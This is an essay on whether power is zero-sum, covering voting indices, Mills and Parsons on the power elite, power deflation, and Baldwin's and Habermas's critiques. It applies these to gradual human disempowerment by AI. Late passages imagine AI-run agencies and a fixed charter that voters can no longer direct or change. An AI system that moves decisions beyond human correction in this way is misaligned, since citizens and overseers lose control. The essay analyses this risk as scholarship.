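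A human could also secretly control the device. If Anna chooses its answers, she decides 80% of matters alone and is decisive on half of the rest, so her Banzhaf value is 0.9. Ben and Carla each have 0.1, the same as if a coin chose the answers. They can therefore know how much power they have lost without knowing whether anyone has gained it.

All these figures assume that the voters cannot get rid of the device. If two of them could vote to switch it off, they would still have power over the 80%, though they might seldom use it.

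### Preferences and informal influence

The usual objection to voting indices is that they ignore most of what gives people influence. From 1995, the four largest members of the European Union had equal voting weights in the Council of Ministers, but their influence also depended on diplomatic skill, political weight, and how much each government cared about the issue. Napel adds that shared interests and personal friendships can matter more than the voting rule in a particular decision, so an index may do little to help predict the result.

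Felsenthal and Machover reply that the indices measure only what the rule itself gives each voter. They compare equal voting power to equality before the law, which is worth having even though it does not make people equally successful. Coleman likewise thought that analyzing rules was useful for making predictions but not sufficient.

This is a reasonable defence, but the objection weakens the example of unanimity. Suppose Anna and Ben always agree. Carla is then never decisive under majority rule. Under unanimity, she can block whatever the other two want, so if they support half of all proposals, she is decisive half the time and her actual power rises from 0 to 0.5. The result that everyone loses power under unanimity therefore depends on treating the votes as independent.

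The device example does not depend on this. Taking a matter out of the voters' hands cannot make any of them decisive on it, whatever their opinions and alliances. As long as they vote as before on the remaining matters, nobody's chance of being decisive can rise, though the chance of someone like Carla, who was never decisive under majority rule, cannot fall either.

A measure based on the voting rule leaves out informal influence, such as the power Ben may have if he is a friend of the engineer who maintains the device. So the example shows that humans can lose power with no human winner on a clear and widely used measure of influence, but not that a real transfer of decisions to AI would have this result. Assuming a constant total over humans alone would rule out such a loss without examining the case.

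Someone who believes in a fixed total can still reply that the Banzhaf index measures influence and that "power" should mean a share of the prize. That definition is consistent with the mathematics, but adopting it would not change the fact that the three voters decide only a fifth of what they used to.

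## Mills's power elite and Parsons's objection

Disputes about power in real societies rest on rougher evidence than a voting index, because nobody can list every decision a country makes and calculate who could have changed it. The term "zero-sum" entered the study of power through a dispute about the United States in the 1950s. C. Wright Mills (1956) argued in *The Power Elite* that a small elite had come to make the country's largest decisions. Talcott Parsons (1957) replied in *The Distribution of Power in American Society* that Mills had some of his facts wrong and misunderstood what power is.

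### An elite, a stalemate and a mass

Mills thought that three institutions had outgrown all the others. The American economy had once consisted of many small businesses, but two or three hundred giant corporations now dominated it. The federal government had taken over powers that used to be scattered among the states. The armed forces, once small and widely distrusted, had become the largest and most expensive part of government. As each institution grew, its decisions had larger effects on the other two, so their leaders had to take one another into account. The power elite consisted of the corporate executives, senior politicians and generals who shared in decisions of at least national importance.

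Mills did not think the power elite had plotted to take power. Many had similar schooling and careers, and some moved between top posts in different institutions. They also found that working together often made it easier to get what they wanted. Their power came from the posts they held, and Mills wrote that the hundred most powerful Americans would be powerless if they were taken away from their institutions.

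In *The Structure of Power in American Society*, a lecture published in 1958, Mills described two levels below the elite. The middle level consisted of Congress, the trade unions, the farm organisations and the other interest groups that fill the political news. They fought over shares of what the country already had, and blocked one another so often that he called the result a stalemate. They had little say over war and peace. In the spring of 1955, for example, Congress gave up any debate over Formosa (now Taiwan), although the decisions came close to war. The bottom level was a "mass society", in which people got their opinions from the mass media and had few organisations through which to act on them. Independent farmers and small businessmen, who had once had their own political base, by then made up at most a tenth of the labour force.

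Mills thought the many observers who saw American politics as a balance of competing groups had mistaken the middle level of power for the whole. Dahl's later study of New Haven would not have answered this argument, because it looked at schools and redevelopment in one city, which are not matters of national consequence.

Part of Mills's thesis is true by definition. If the power elite are whoever takes the major national decisions, then an elite of some size exists wherever anyone takes them. Mills saw this problem and warned that his definition did not settle how far such people make history. But he also made claims that could be false, namely that few people take these decisions, that they tend to cooperate, and that a great deal depends on what they decide.

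### Parsons on the facts and on the concept

Parsons disputed several of Mills's factual claims. Mills treated Eisenhower's rise to the presidency as a sign of an alliance between generals and big business, but never mentioned Adlai Stevenson, the Democrat who ran against Eisenhower. Mills also believed that a "military metaphysic" dominated the government, but Parsons noted that the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, had been reluctant to join Britain and France in military action against Egypt. Parsons also cited the Department of Agriculture, the Reclamation Service and, increasingly, the Public Health Service as examples of a politically neutral civil service, which Mills considered almost nonexistent.

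The Egyptian case counts against the claim that military thinking dominated the government, but it does not show that many people took part in the decision, since a very small group can decide to stay out of a war. Mills listed the Middle East crisis of 1957 among the matters that had largely bypassed Congress. Parsons's point about the civil service is a better objection, because career officials with their own expertise and standing can limit what an elite does. Parsons thought such officials mattered even in the Foreign Service, which worked closest to the decisions that most concerned Mills.

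Scott (2017), in *Parsons's Critique of the Power Elite Thesis*, puts Parsons close to Dahl and Polsby, who also saw American politics as pluralist. In Scott's account, Parsons went further because he wanted a new theory of power as well as a rebuttal of Mills.

Parsons's theory of power started from an objection to how Mills used the word. In passages that Read quotes, Parsons wrote that Mills treated power only as power over others, which its holders use to get what they want "by preventing another group, the 'outs,' from getting what it wants".

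Parsons compared power with wealth. Two people cannot each be the sole owner of the same field, so people have to divide wealth, and they quarrel over the division. But someone must first clear the field and grow something on it. An economist who studied only the quarrel could not explain why one country is richer than another. Parsons thought Mills had made the same mistake by studying only how power is divided. A society must produce power before anyone can divide it, and people can then use it, like wealth, for many purposes.

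The society produces the capacity to mobilise its resources for goals to which the public has committed itself, or may do so. Suppose a river keeps flooding the towns along it, and no single town can afford a barrier. The towns set up a river authority that can tax them all, buy land and hire engineers. Together they can now stop the floods. They may also quarrel over who runs the authority and whose land it takes, and there one town's gain may well be another's loss.

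Parsons therefore distinguished distributive from collective power. Distributive power is the power some members of a society have at the expense of others. The towns in the example compete for it when they compete for control of the authority. Collective power is the power a group has over nature or outsiders when its members act together, such as the towns' ability to stop the floods. Both depend on the same institution, because collective power often requires some people to have power over others. The authority could hardly build a barrier if any landowner could refuse to sell.

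If this is right, the growth of a central institution does not by itself show that anyone has lost power. The head of the river authority can do things that no mayor could do before, and the towns can do more too. Mills had described the growth of the federal government mainly as the rise of the people at its top. Parsons also wanted to know what new things the country could do as a result. He later developed the comparison with wealth into a theory of power as a medium like money.

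### Did Mills believe in a fixed total?

Parsons's charge fits much of what Mills wrote. Mills defined the powerful as those who can realise their will even if others resist it. He also described the federal executive as absorbing powers that others had held, which is a transfer. But he did not say the total amount of power was fixed, and his account of history implies that it had grown enormously.

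Mills described the history of modern society as "the enlargement and the centralization of the means of power", meaning that there was more power in total and fewer people held it. He wrote that Caesar could do less with Rome than Napoleon with France, and Napoleon less with France than Lenin with Russia. By Mills's time, a few people in Washington or Moscow could devastate continents within days. Caesar could not have gained that ability by taking power from other Romans.

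An invented example shows how the two changes can combine. Suppose the elite has 20 units of power and everyone else has 80. A century later, the elite has 240 and everyone else has 60. The elite has gained 220 units, though everyone else has lost only 20, because the total has risen from 100 to 300. If the total had stayed at 100, the elite could have gained at most 80.

The elite could also gain power over matters that nobody had controlled before. Mills thought that the American government had grown up around domestic disputes and had no suitable institutions for handling foreign affairs democratically, and that the elite had grown largely in this vacuum. To that extent, the elite did not take its power over foreign affairs from voters.

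He also described losses that gave nobody an equal gain. The groups at the middle level resemble the three voters under a rule of unanimity because each can stop the others and few can start anything. At the bottom, people lost the will to decide because they had no means of carrying out a decision. Mills thought someone could destroy the public suddenly, but that it could also wither over a generation.

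Mills showed more clearly that the power to destroy had grown than that power in general had, so his evidence of growth is less complete than his comparison with Caesar suggests. He wrote mostly about the means of power, and larger means do not always let people do proportionately more. Nuclear weapons are useless for building a school, and when two enemies both have them, each is less free to use its own.

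Still, Mills does not seem to have been committed to a fixed total of power. He cared most about distributive power, and he thought the growing total had made its concentration more dangerous.

Even if Parsons's concept of power is correct, it does not refute Mills's thesis about the elite. For that, Parsons needed his facts about parties and the civil service. Read argues that a variable-sum theory must be able to describe oligarchies, dictatorships and slave systems, because all of these have existed. An irresponsible elite might even gain power while the society as a whole, and most people in it, lost power. Read thinks it unfortunate that Parsons introduced his concept while defending American society, since the concept and the defence are separate matters.

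### Mills's reply

In *The Sociological Imagination* (1959), Mills attacked the general theory that Parsons had set out in *The Social System* (1951). According to that theory, institutions consist of roles, and people keep to their roles largely because they have internalized shared values. Mills did not address whether the total amount of power is fixed.

Mills thought Parsons overlooked the obvious fact that in an army, a factory or a family, some people's expectations count for more than others' because those people have more power. He also thought that what Parsons called shared values were mostly "legitimations", the ideas that rulers use to justify their position, such as the divine right of kings or the will of the people. In his view, Parsons had confused the justification of a government with its cause. People may share values because their rulers have imposed them.

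Parsons's definition of power refers to goals with a public commitment behind them. Someone has to obtain that commitment, and Mills counted the ability to manage and manipulate consent among the means of power. He distinguished authority, which people obey willingly because they think it justified, from manipulation, which they do not notice. If leaders trick a country into supporting a war, the ability to wage it might count as the country's power under Parsons's definition, but Mills would count it as the leaders' power. Mills also doubted that rulers needed much consent, since a government can last for a long time if its citizens pay no attention to politics.

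Mills was not entirely fair to Parsons, who had called a complete match between private and collective interests a limiting case, like a frictionless machine. But the objection about consent is a good one, and it applies well beyond the United States. It shows that an increase in collective power may be an increase in what a few people can do with everyone else's effort. It does not show that the total is fixed, because leaders who deceive their citizens into building an army have still created a new army.

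### Drift

Mills thought that some important things happen without anyone deciding them. Where the means of power are simple and scattered, he wrote in the lecture, countless people each change their own surroundings a little, and together these changes gradually alter the structure of society. He called this history by drift. His example was the free market, in which buyers and sellers make ten thousand decisions a minute and together shape an economy that none of them planned.

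A village can decline as families move to the city for work, one after another, until the school has too few pupils and closes. The people who remain can no longer do some of the things the village used to do together, and no one else has gained the power to do them.

Mills gave a more exact account in *The Causes of World War III* (1958), in passages reproduced by *C.Wright Mills On*, a collection of extracts for students. An event is a matter of "fate", in his sense, if it is beyond the control of any group that is

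- compact enough for others to identify,
- powerful enough for its decisions to matter, and
- able to foresee the consequences, and so to answer for them.

Mills therefore had his own explanation of how things can happen with no winner, but he thought it no longer fitted the United States. When most firms were small, many could fail without much effect elsewhere. Once a few hundred corporations, a strong executive branch and a huge military controlled most of the means of power, a few people's decisions could change the conditions everyone else lived under.

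Mills considered the objection that large institutions "run themselves", so that the people at the top only do what their roles require. He replied that such people can refuse their roles or change them. He pointed out that Truman and a few others decided to drop the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and that a small circle debated and rejected Admiral Radford's proposal to bomb the troops around Dien Bien Phu, where the French were fighting in Indochina. He thought that calling such events drift excuses the people responsible for them.

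These examples are convincing, but nearly all of them are about war, where small groups have often made the decisions. Mills claimed that leaders could also control slumps and prosperity, but he gave much weaker examples of this. He accepted that countless small decisions still affect history, so one can agree with him about Hiroshima and still think that drift explains much of how Americans came to work and live.

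Foresight also poses a difficulty for Mills. He admitted that leaders are often blinded by their own errors and that their decisions often have unintended results. If nobody could have foreseen a result, his definition makes it a matter of fate, even when the people who caused it were few and powerful. Yet he wanted to hold the elite responsible for its failures. One of the reviews in Dissent's *The "Power Elite": Two Views* agreed that the elite was guilty, but found no basis in Mills's theory for calling it irresponsible. Mills could reply that leaders often could have foreseen the results they missed. That would cover negligence, but not results that nobody could have predicted.

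### Two questions about gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment looks much like drift, since many small acts of delegation would add up to a result that nobody chose. But Mills associated drift with means of power that were weak and scattered, and decision with means that were enormous and centralised. In the AI case, the means would be enormous, but decisions about using them would be scattered among many people and systems.

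A society might also move from decision to drift, the reverse of the change Mills saw in the United States. In the societies where he thought drift was normal, nobody had ever controlled the general course of events, so nobody could lose that control. A modern elite has some control, and if it delegated so many decisions that society began to drift, it would lose that control without other people necessarily gaining it.

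Mills would ask who decides, or fails to decide. Including those who fail to decide makes it harder to show that there is no human winner. For Mills, holding a post from which one could decide matters more than using it, and a failure to act may have larger effects than any decision. A board of directors that could still stop an AI system is therefore powerful, even if it has left the system alone for ten years.

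Mills's emphasis on what people could decide also suggests roughly when an elite would stop being one. Some people see the heads of AI companies as a new elite. They would remain powerful in Mills's sense only if they could still change what their systems do and foresee the results. If they kept their titles but could do neither, they would be in much the same position as the hundred powerful Americans whom Mills imagined without their institutions.

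Parsons's objection leads us to ask instead whether the capacity for common action has grown or shrunk. Suppose AI systems run a country's health service and can vaccinate the whole population in a week, which used to take a year. If a vote in parliament can still start or stop a campaign, the country has gained collective power, although officials now do very little of the work. If the systems choose the campaigns and no vote affects that choice, citizens may be healthier, but they have lost the capacity to pursue a goal they have agreed on.

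Who decides and how much people can do together are separate questions. A dictator might decide everything in a country whether its capacity for common action was growing or collapsing. In the nineteenth-century economy as Mills described it, nobody decided the overall course of events, but Americans could do more together as the country grew richer. For humans to lose power with no human winner, their capacity for common action would have to shrink, and no group of people could be left in a position to decide what happened.

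## Parsons's comparison of power with money, and how power can shrink

Parsons thought that a society's capacity for common action could shrink without anyone taking it over, much as a country's money supply can shrink without a theft. He made the comparison in *On the Concept of Political Power* (1963), six years after his reply to Mills. Read considers it the most fully developed case for treating power as variable-sum, because Parsons tried to explain shared gains and losses of power as well as cases in which one person's gain equals another's loss.

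### Power as a medium

In a barter economy, a baker who wants shoes has to find a shoemaker who wants bread. With money he does not have to, because people accept it for what it will buy, even though they cannot eat or wear it. Parsons called anything that works this way a generalized medium, and he thought political power was one too. According to Scott, Parsons identified four ways of getting people to comply and matched each with a medium: inducement with money, coercion with political power, persuasion with influence, and appeals to moral commitments with value commitments.

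Politics can work like barter. A farmer might vote for whichever candidate promises to repave his road, then lose interest in the candidate once the road is done. Parsons thought a complex modern state could not run on such deals. According to the political scientist Karl Deutsch, the government instead accepts responsibility for running the country in general, and citizens give it general support, to some extent even when they dislike a particular policy. Deutsch worked with Parsons on the comparison of power with money, and Baldwin quotes him in *Money and Power* (1971).

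Parsons defined power as a generalized capacity to get the members of an organized group to meet binding obligations. The obligations must be legitimate, meaning justified by their contribution to the group's goals, and people must expect a penalty if they refuse. A tax demand usually meets these conditions. The tax office does not have to persuade each taxpayer or offer a particular service in return, and it seldom has to seize property.

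This definition is narrower than Dahl's. A robber with a gun has power over his victim in Dahl's sense, because the victim would not otherwise hand over his wallet. Parsons would not have called this power, because the victim has no obligation to hand it over.

Parsons compared force with the gold that once backed paper currencies. While people trust a banknote, few ask for gold, and while they accept a government's authority, few wait for the police before paying their taxes. Force matters most when that trust fails, but no government has enough police to make everyone obey at once, just as no bank has enough cash to pay all its depositors on the same day.

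### How banks create money

Suppose a country's only bank receives 100 in cash and must keep a tenth of all deposits in reserve. It keeps 10 and lends 90 to a builder. The builder pays his workers and suppliers, who deposit the 90. The bank keeps 9 of this and lends 81, and so on. If all the money comes back to the bank each time, total deposits approach

$$100 + 90 + 81 + \dots = \frac{100}{0.1} = 1{,}000.$$

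The bank then has 100 in cash, and its borrowers owe it 900. Its customers have 1,000 to spend, although the country has only 100 in cash.

According to Baldwin, both Deutsch and Coleman mistakenly assumed that banks lend more than people have deposited with them. In the example, loans of 900 remain below deposits of 1,000, and they reach 900 only because people keep depositing the borrowed money. If the builder's workers had kept their wages at home, the bank could not have made the next loan.

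If the bank must now hold cash for every deposit, it calls in its loans, and the borrowers sell what they can to repay them. As they repay, the bank cancels deposits and debts together, so deposits fall from 1,000 to 100 and nobody holds the missing 900.

The debts have gone too. Before the contraction, customers had claims of 1,000 on the bank and borrowers owed it 900, a net claim of 100. Afterwards, customers have claims of 100 and nobody owes anything. The country is as rich on paper as it was, but everyone has less money to trade with, and the builder may have sold his tools and left a house half finished.

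### From banks to governments

In Parsons's comparison, voters resemble depositors. They give a government their support without specifying everything it is for, and they can take it back at the next election. In the meantime, its leaders can commit that support to projects that no voter demanded, just as a bank lends money without asking its depositors. The other steps also have rough counterparts:

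| Bank | Government |
|---|---|
| Deposits | General support, including votes |
| Cash in reserve | What the government can deliver or enforce at once |
| Loans | Commitments to programmes that voters did not specifically demand |
| Money that returns to the bank | Renewed support from people who approve of the results |
| Borrowers' debts | Obligations to pay taxes and follow the rules |
| A run on the bank | Demands from many people at once for immediate returns |

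The same numbers can apply to enforcement. Suppose a government has enough police to enforce 100 orders a month, and people obey nine orders in ten without enforcement. The government can issue 1,000 orders a month and expect people to carry out all of them. If everyone starts waiting for the police, people will carry out only 100. Nobody else has gained the ability to get the other 900 carried out, and the people who would have obeyed them are free to do something else.

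According to Read, Parsons's main example of newly created power was the New Deal, the programmes that expanded the American government's role in the economy under Franklin Roosevelt in the 1930s. The example fits the comparison with money fairly well. Roosevelt campaigned in 1932 partly on cutting federal spending, so his voters had hardly asked for the national pension scheme he signed into law in 1935. They gave him general support, he committed it to something new, and in 1936 they re-elected him by a huge margin. The re-election corresponds to the builder's workers putting their wages in the bank.

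Some people did lose power under the New Deal. Employers who now had to bargain with trade unions could no longer set wages alone. Parsons could accept these losses because his claim is about the total amount of power, which could still grow if the new things the government and its supporters could do outweighed what others lost.

Parsons also thought the total amount of power could stay fixed for a time. If officials only carry out routine duties and nobody takes on new commitments, one office can gain power only if another loses it. He compared this with an economy without net new investment, where people still enjoy the wealth they have created but can get a larger share only at someone else's expense. On this view, constant-sum power is a special case that ends when enough people feel that something must be done and accept new obligations so that their leaders can do it.

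### Power deflation

Parsons called the reverse process power deflation. It begins when people no longer trust a government's commitments. They want specific returns at once for their support, or they obey only when forced. The government then drops long-term projects to meet immediate demands, and each cancelled project gives people another reason to doubt its promises. It may turn to force to make up for the missing trust, but force takes up resources, since officers who are guarding one tax collector cannot guard another at the same time.

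His example was McCarthyism. In the early 1950s, Senator Joseph McCarthy accused many government officials and others of communist sympathies, often with little evidence. Parsons saw this as "a deflationary spiral in the political field" (quoted in Read). Officials normally make many decisions without proving their good faith each time, but McCarthy and his allies wanted immediate proof of loyalty. In a companion paper on influence, Parsons likened the demand for absolute loyalty to a demand for a return to the gold standard.

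McCarthy gained a good deal of power for a few years, so the officials' loss had a human winner. But he did not gain all the power they lost. Being able to end a diplomat's career did not enable him to negotiate a treaty in the diplomat's place.

Parsons's interpretation is plausible, but he did not measure the fall in power. The federal government was fighting a war in Korea at the time and greatly enlarging its armed forces. If McCarthyism reduced the government's power, it probably did so in some fields, such as diplomacy, while its power in others was growing.

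### Does anyone gain from a deflation?

Nobody holds the missing 900, but this doesn't establish a loss without a winner, because people who kept their cash gain purchasing power if prices fall. Baldwin warns against confusing falling prices, the usual meaning of "deflation", with a contraction of credit. If the amount of money and all prices both fall by nine-tenths, the remaining money buys as much as the larger amount did before, and anyone who kept their cash can buy ten times as much with it.

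Real deflations rarely work so smoothly, because debts do not shrink with prices, and firms that cannot repay them go out of business. Still, people with cash often do well in a crisis, and the same may be true of people who command force. Suppose a civilian government loses the public's trust. A general may then be able to close a newspaper, which he could not have done a year earlier, because nobody trusts the courts or ministers enough to rally behind them. He is a human winner, even if the country can do far less.

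Parsons's comparison shows that a contraction of trust need not have a winner, but it cannot rule one out in a given case. Finding out whether someone has won requires looking at what the people who still have means of power can now do with them.

### Baldwin's objections

Baldwin thought Parsons should have compared power with purchasing power rather than with money. Money is a resource, whereas purchasing power is a relation in which a buyer gets a seller to sell something. Robinson Crusoe could have had a chest full of coins, but he would have had no purchasing power until someone arrived who would sell to him. A trader with a reputation for honesty may be able to buy goods without money. If political power means getting people to do things, its economic counterpart is purchasing power, and Parsons confused power with one of the means of exercising it.

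Baldwin considers symbols of legitimate office, such as titles, badges and uniforms, the closest political counterpart to money. In a western, when a town's representative pins a sheriff's badge on a stranger, the stranger can give orders that people will follow. Even someone who is not a policeman may get people to obey for a while by wearing a police uniform. But if everybody wore one, real policemen's uniforms would carry much less authority.

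Scott, who is more sympathetic to Parsons and wants to rebuild his scheme, makes much the same criticism. He thinks Parsons failed to distinguish the symbolic medium from the kind of power people exercise through it. Parsons discussed mainly the medium when he wrote about money, but when he wrote about political power he discussed mainly how people control one another, and left it unclear what passes from one person to another.

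Parsons could reply that by power he meant a capacity, not a badge or a single act of obedience. This is a reasonable use of the word, close to what this dispute calls "power to". But the objection still matters when we ask whether power has shrunk, because counting the symbols of power can give the wrong answer. A government can lose half its offices and be obeyed as well as ever, or keep all its titles and uniforms while people stop obeying it.

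Baldwin also denied that Parsons needed the comparison with money to show that power is variable-sum. Parsons had attributed the constant-sum view to Dahl, and to Harold Lasswell and Abraham Kaplan, all of whom defined power as a relation. Baldwin showed that their definitions don't imply this view. For example, Crusoe and Friday have no political power while they live on separate islands. When Friday moves to Crusoe's island, both may gain some, because each can now affect what the other does. If Crusoe handcuffs himself to Friday, each can drag the other about more easily.

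If Friday then sails away, each man loses whatever power he had over the other, and there is no third person on the island to gain it. Friday may be glad that he no longer has to do what Crusoe wants, but Baldwin points out that Dahl, Lasswell and Kaplan did not count control over one's own behaviour as political power. On their definitions, Friday has gained freedom and lost power. Similarly, the people in the enforcement example who no longer have to obey 900 orders have gained freedom but not power over anyone.

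Baldwin concluded that Parsons had "solved" a problem that did not exist. This is a fair defence of Dahl, but the problem did exist for some political scientists. Riker had proposed analysing democratic politics as a zero-sum game only a year before Parsons's paper appeared.

Parsons's comparison of force with gold is weaker. Baldwin wrote that most economists would call it simply wrong to say that gold gives money its value. Gold is valuable because people want it, and its role in monetary systems has changed a great deal. In the United States, it ceased to be legal tender in 1933. Baldwin suspected that Parsons had in mind an arrangement that certain countries used for a few years before the Second World War. Force has no fixed role in politics either. Parsons can give up the idea that power ultimately rests on force and still hold that governments keep force in reserve, but how much they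 need, and what it costs them, will differ from one society to another.

### Measuring, storing and justifying power

People can compare two sums of money at a glance. Baldwin thought the lack of a similar unit for power was a serious problem. In an economy with 500,000 goods and no money, each good would have 499,999 prices, one in terms of each of the others. Money solves this problem by giving people a common measure of value, and they could hardly use it as a medium of exchange if it didn't. Politics has no such measure, so nobody knows how many votes in a town council are worth one judge's signature.

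Baldwin thought political power lacks a standard measure because people have not agreed on one, as they have agreed to value goods in money, and not because power is unmeasurable by nature. He also doubted that a political currency that worked everywhere would be a good thing. A policeman's badge lets him stop a car but not set its price, and this limit makes the badge a poor substitute for money but keeps citizens safer. Under a totalitarian government, membership of the ruling party may get people obeyed in shops, at parties and in other people's homes.

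The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas also objected to the comparison, in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). He argued that people cannot measure power as they measure money, or store it as reliably. For example, a prime minister who gave no orders for thirty years would probably no longer be obeyed, whereas someone could leave coins in a vault for that long and still have them.

Without a measure of power, we cannot say that a country lost nine-tenths of it, as the figures in the banking example might suggest, but we can still recognise a shared loss. If all the towns along a river could once get a flood barrier built and none of them can now, each has lost something important. The difficulty of storing power seems a weaker objection to Parsons, since he compared power mainly with bank credit, which also disappears when people lose confidence in it.

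Habermas's other objection is more serious. He argues that power needs a justification that money does not. Buyers and sellers can each refuse a bad bargain, so neither has to explain why the exchange serves the public good. A person under orders is at a disadvantage from the start and may reasonably ask why he should obey. The usual answer is that the orders serve goals he shares with the person giving them, and he can dispute that.

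Parsons made legitimacy part of his definition of power, so he could accept much of this. (In 1968, Giddens complained that the same definition left too little room for power used against people's interests.) But if Parsons accepts it, he must also accept that a loss of trust in government may be quite unlike a financial panic. A panic can ruin a sound bank, whereas citizens who withdraw support from a government that has lied to them may have judged it correctly and may have wanted it to lose power, although the term "deflation" makes that loss sound like a fault in the system.

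The sociologist Kuenzler replies that Habermas's own theory also depends on treating power as a medium like money. Habermas does describe money and power as media that can replace language in coordinating what people do. So the disagreement is over how far the comparison holds, and both men thought it held to some extent.

### When people stop trusting institutions that no longer need them

Power deflation fits one version of gradual disempowerment quite closely. Suppose a government asks workers to let AI systems take over their jobs and promises to tax the automated firms and pay everyone an income for life. Once the government no longer depends on its citizens' work and taxes, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, it can break this promise with little risk. Citizens may see this and decide the promise is worthless, even if the ministers who made it are sincere.

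Some workers might then refuse to cooperate unless they get a lump sum immediately. Landowners who would once have let a power line cross their fields in return for cheaper electricity in the future might want cash first. Parents might avoid a vaccination campaign because they no longer believe the health service has any reason to care about their children. As the government spends more to buy consent, it has less for projects that take thirty years to pay off, and people see even less reason to wait. The government can no longer commit the country to a common goal, and neither can anyone else.

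A guarantee might stop the spiral. Bank runs became much rarer in the United States after the federal government introduced deposit insurance in 1933, because depositors no longer had to guess whether their bank was sound. A constitutional right to the promised income, enforced by independent courts, might reassure citizens in a similar way. But insurance is useful only if the insurer can pay when the bank cannot. If the courts rely on the same AI systems as the ministry, and nobody outside those systems can check what they do, the guarantee would be worth little more than the original promise.

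The government might also manage without trust. Parsons's comparison depends on force being scarce. In the enforcement example, the police could enforce only 100 of 1,000 orders, so the government lost nine-tenths of what it could get done when people stopped obeying willingly. If automated surveillance and policing let it enforce all 1,000, it would lose almost nothing.

A government that relied on cheap enforcement would still have lost power in Parsons's sense, because people would obey out of fear and not because they recognised an obligation. It would be as powerful as ever in Dahl's sense, though. Cheap enforcement could therefore spare the people who direct the police from a deflation that would otherwise hurt everyone.

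A run on such a government would also do less damage than a run on a bank. Depositors can ruin a bank that depends on their deposits, but citizens who withdraw their support from a government that doesn't need it may only reduce their own ability to act together.

### When AI-run institutions keep people's trust

Parsons's idea fits much less well if AI-run institutions go on working and people go on trusting them. Imagine an agency that uses AI systems to assess taxes, pay benefits and grant planning permission. It is quicker and fairer than the offices it replaced, and people follow its decisions without being forced to. Ministers give it instructions for some years, then give it fewer because it seems to do better without them. Eventually nobody in government knows how to change what it does. Elections continue, but the results no longer affect the agency.

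Power has not deflated here, since people still give the agency their general support without asking for special favours in return, and it can take on large projects. By one measure, the agency's capacity to get binding decisions carried out, its power might even have grown. Parsons was concerned with the power of the whole system, whatever part its members had in it, and the system here is doing well even though the voters have lost their say.

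Habermas made a more general criticism that applies here. In a passage reproduced on the website Social Theory Applied (2014), he argues that inflation and deflation are only accidental, temporary disturbances of a balance between systems, so Parsons could not use them to explain the lasting tendencies in modern society that had worried Marx, Durkheim and Weber. In *The Tasks of a Critical Theory of Society*, the last part of his 1981 book, Habermas extends the criticism to Niklas Luhmann, who revised Parsons's account of power as a medium. An observer of the whole system may see only an unbalanced exchange when the people involved feel that their identity is threatened.

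The example of the trusted agency is even harder for Parsons, since the observer might not see any imbalance. But Parsons did not have to claim that every loss of power is a deflation, and his comparison with banking helps describe what the voters have lost. Depositors can move their money elsewhere. Voters are like them only if they can move their support from one set of leaders to another with different plans. If they cannot, they are like customers of a bank that has plenty of money but no longer allows withdrawals. Those customers may be satisfied until one of them tries to close an account.

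One can test whether the voters have lost their say without knowing who, if anyone, has gained from it. A newly elected government could order a change that the agency's systems advise against, and one could then see whether the change happens. An opinion poll would be little help, since the agency may be very popular with voters even if they have lost their say.

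## The power of a society and the power of its members

Parsons's theory has trouble accounting for an agency that voters trust but cannot direct, because he treated power as belonging to a society as a whole. Read considers this his greatest shortcoming. In his reply to Mills, Parsons described wealth as available to individuals and small groups as well as to the whole society, but he never said the same about power. He explained how the power of a political system can grow, but not how much of the increase reaches a class, a party or a single citizen. Read compares him to an economist who can track a country's GDP but cannot say anything meaningful about its median household income.

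Suppose ten households each earn 10, for a total of 100. If one household's income rises to 150 and the other nine incomes fall to 8 each, the total rises to 222 and the median falls from 10 to 8. An economist who knew only the total would think the country was doing very well.

The problem is worse for power than for income. If a country's income rises and all of it goes to households, at least one household's income must rise. But a society's power is not the sum of its members' powers, so it can increase even if nobody's power does. An army that replaced its soldiers and officers with AI systems might win more battles without giving anyone in the country more say over when it fights.

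Read also finds it unclear whether Parsons's citizens accept obligations in order to gain power themselves or to give it to someone else. An oligarchy could create power in the way Parsons describes just as well as a democracy could.

### Mann's account of the first states

In *The Sources of Social Power*, Michael Mann (1986) used Parsons's idea of collective power to explain how states began, so his account is a good test of that idea. He thought collective power grew enormously from about 3000 BC in Mesopotamia, Egypt and a few other places. In a later chapter, *The first empires of domination* (online 2013), he counts about six broadly similar societies and says collective power grew exponentially in them.

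Yet Mann also thought that most people lost by it. For most of prehistory, in his account, people had evaded lasting power over them. Farming on irrigated river plains made this much harder. A family that left to escape a greedy chief would lose the canal its grandparents had dug and that it lived off. Mann called the result a social cage. In phrases that Read quotes, most people were "constrained to accept civilization" by "the closing of the escape route", and had to deepen relationships that they might once have avoided. Mann did not think one could separate the usefulness of these states from their exploitation; for example, the same officials might keep the canals clear and take the grain.

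The growth of collective power is the better supported half of this account. Archaeologists have found canals, temples and city walls that no single village could have built, and clay tablets on which Mesopotamian officials recorded workers and their rations. The loss of power is mostly reconstruction, and Read calls Mann's whole narrative speculative. Confirming it would require knowing how easily people could leave before anyone kept written records, and how many later wanted to leave and could not. One cannot tell from the ruins of a canal whether farmers stayed because they felt trapped or because they liked having a regular harvest.

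Domhoff (2012), in *An Invitation to a Four-Network Theory of Power*, gives a similar order, in which power based on cooperation came first and power over other members of the society came much later. But he draws partly on Mann's theory, so his agreement is not independent confirmation.

The Soviet Union is a better documented case of the same combination. Its industrial and military capacity grew quickly in the 1930s, while the government forced peasants onto collective farms and denied most of them the internal passports they needed to move to a city. So a society's power can rise while most of its members lose power, whether or not Mann is right about Mesopotamia. In both cases, though, there were human winners, because the rulers gained a great deal.

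### When total power rises and people lose it

AI could produce the same combination without the rulers. Suppose a country adopts a charter that commits its institutions to preventing floods, curing diseases and doubling output every twenty years. AI systems gradually take over the institutions and meet every target. A century later, most people would prefer slower growth and more forest, but no vote, strike or ministerial order can change the charter.

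By Parsons's definition, this country seems to have more power than any country today, because it reliably mobilises its resources for goals the public committed itself to. Its inhabitants have lost the power to choose those goals, though nobody else may have gained it. Gradual disempowerment can therefore happen while total power rises. The country would show none of the usual signs of a failing state, such as unpaid taxes and abandoned projects.

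It helps to consider two quantities separately. The total is what the society's institutions can achieve, whoever directs them. The human part is what people can bring about or prevent, alone or together, including through institutions that they can still direct. Each can rise or fall, which gives four outcomes:

| | Human part rises | Human part falls |
|---|---|---|
| Total rises | Villages set up an electricity cooperative whose members can replace its managers | AI-run institutions meet every target in a charter that nobody can change |
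| Total falls | East Germany's government loses control of its border in 1989, and its citizens can travel and organise freely | An AI-run electricity grid breaks down after people have forgotten how to run one |

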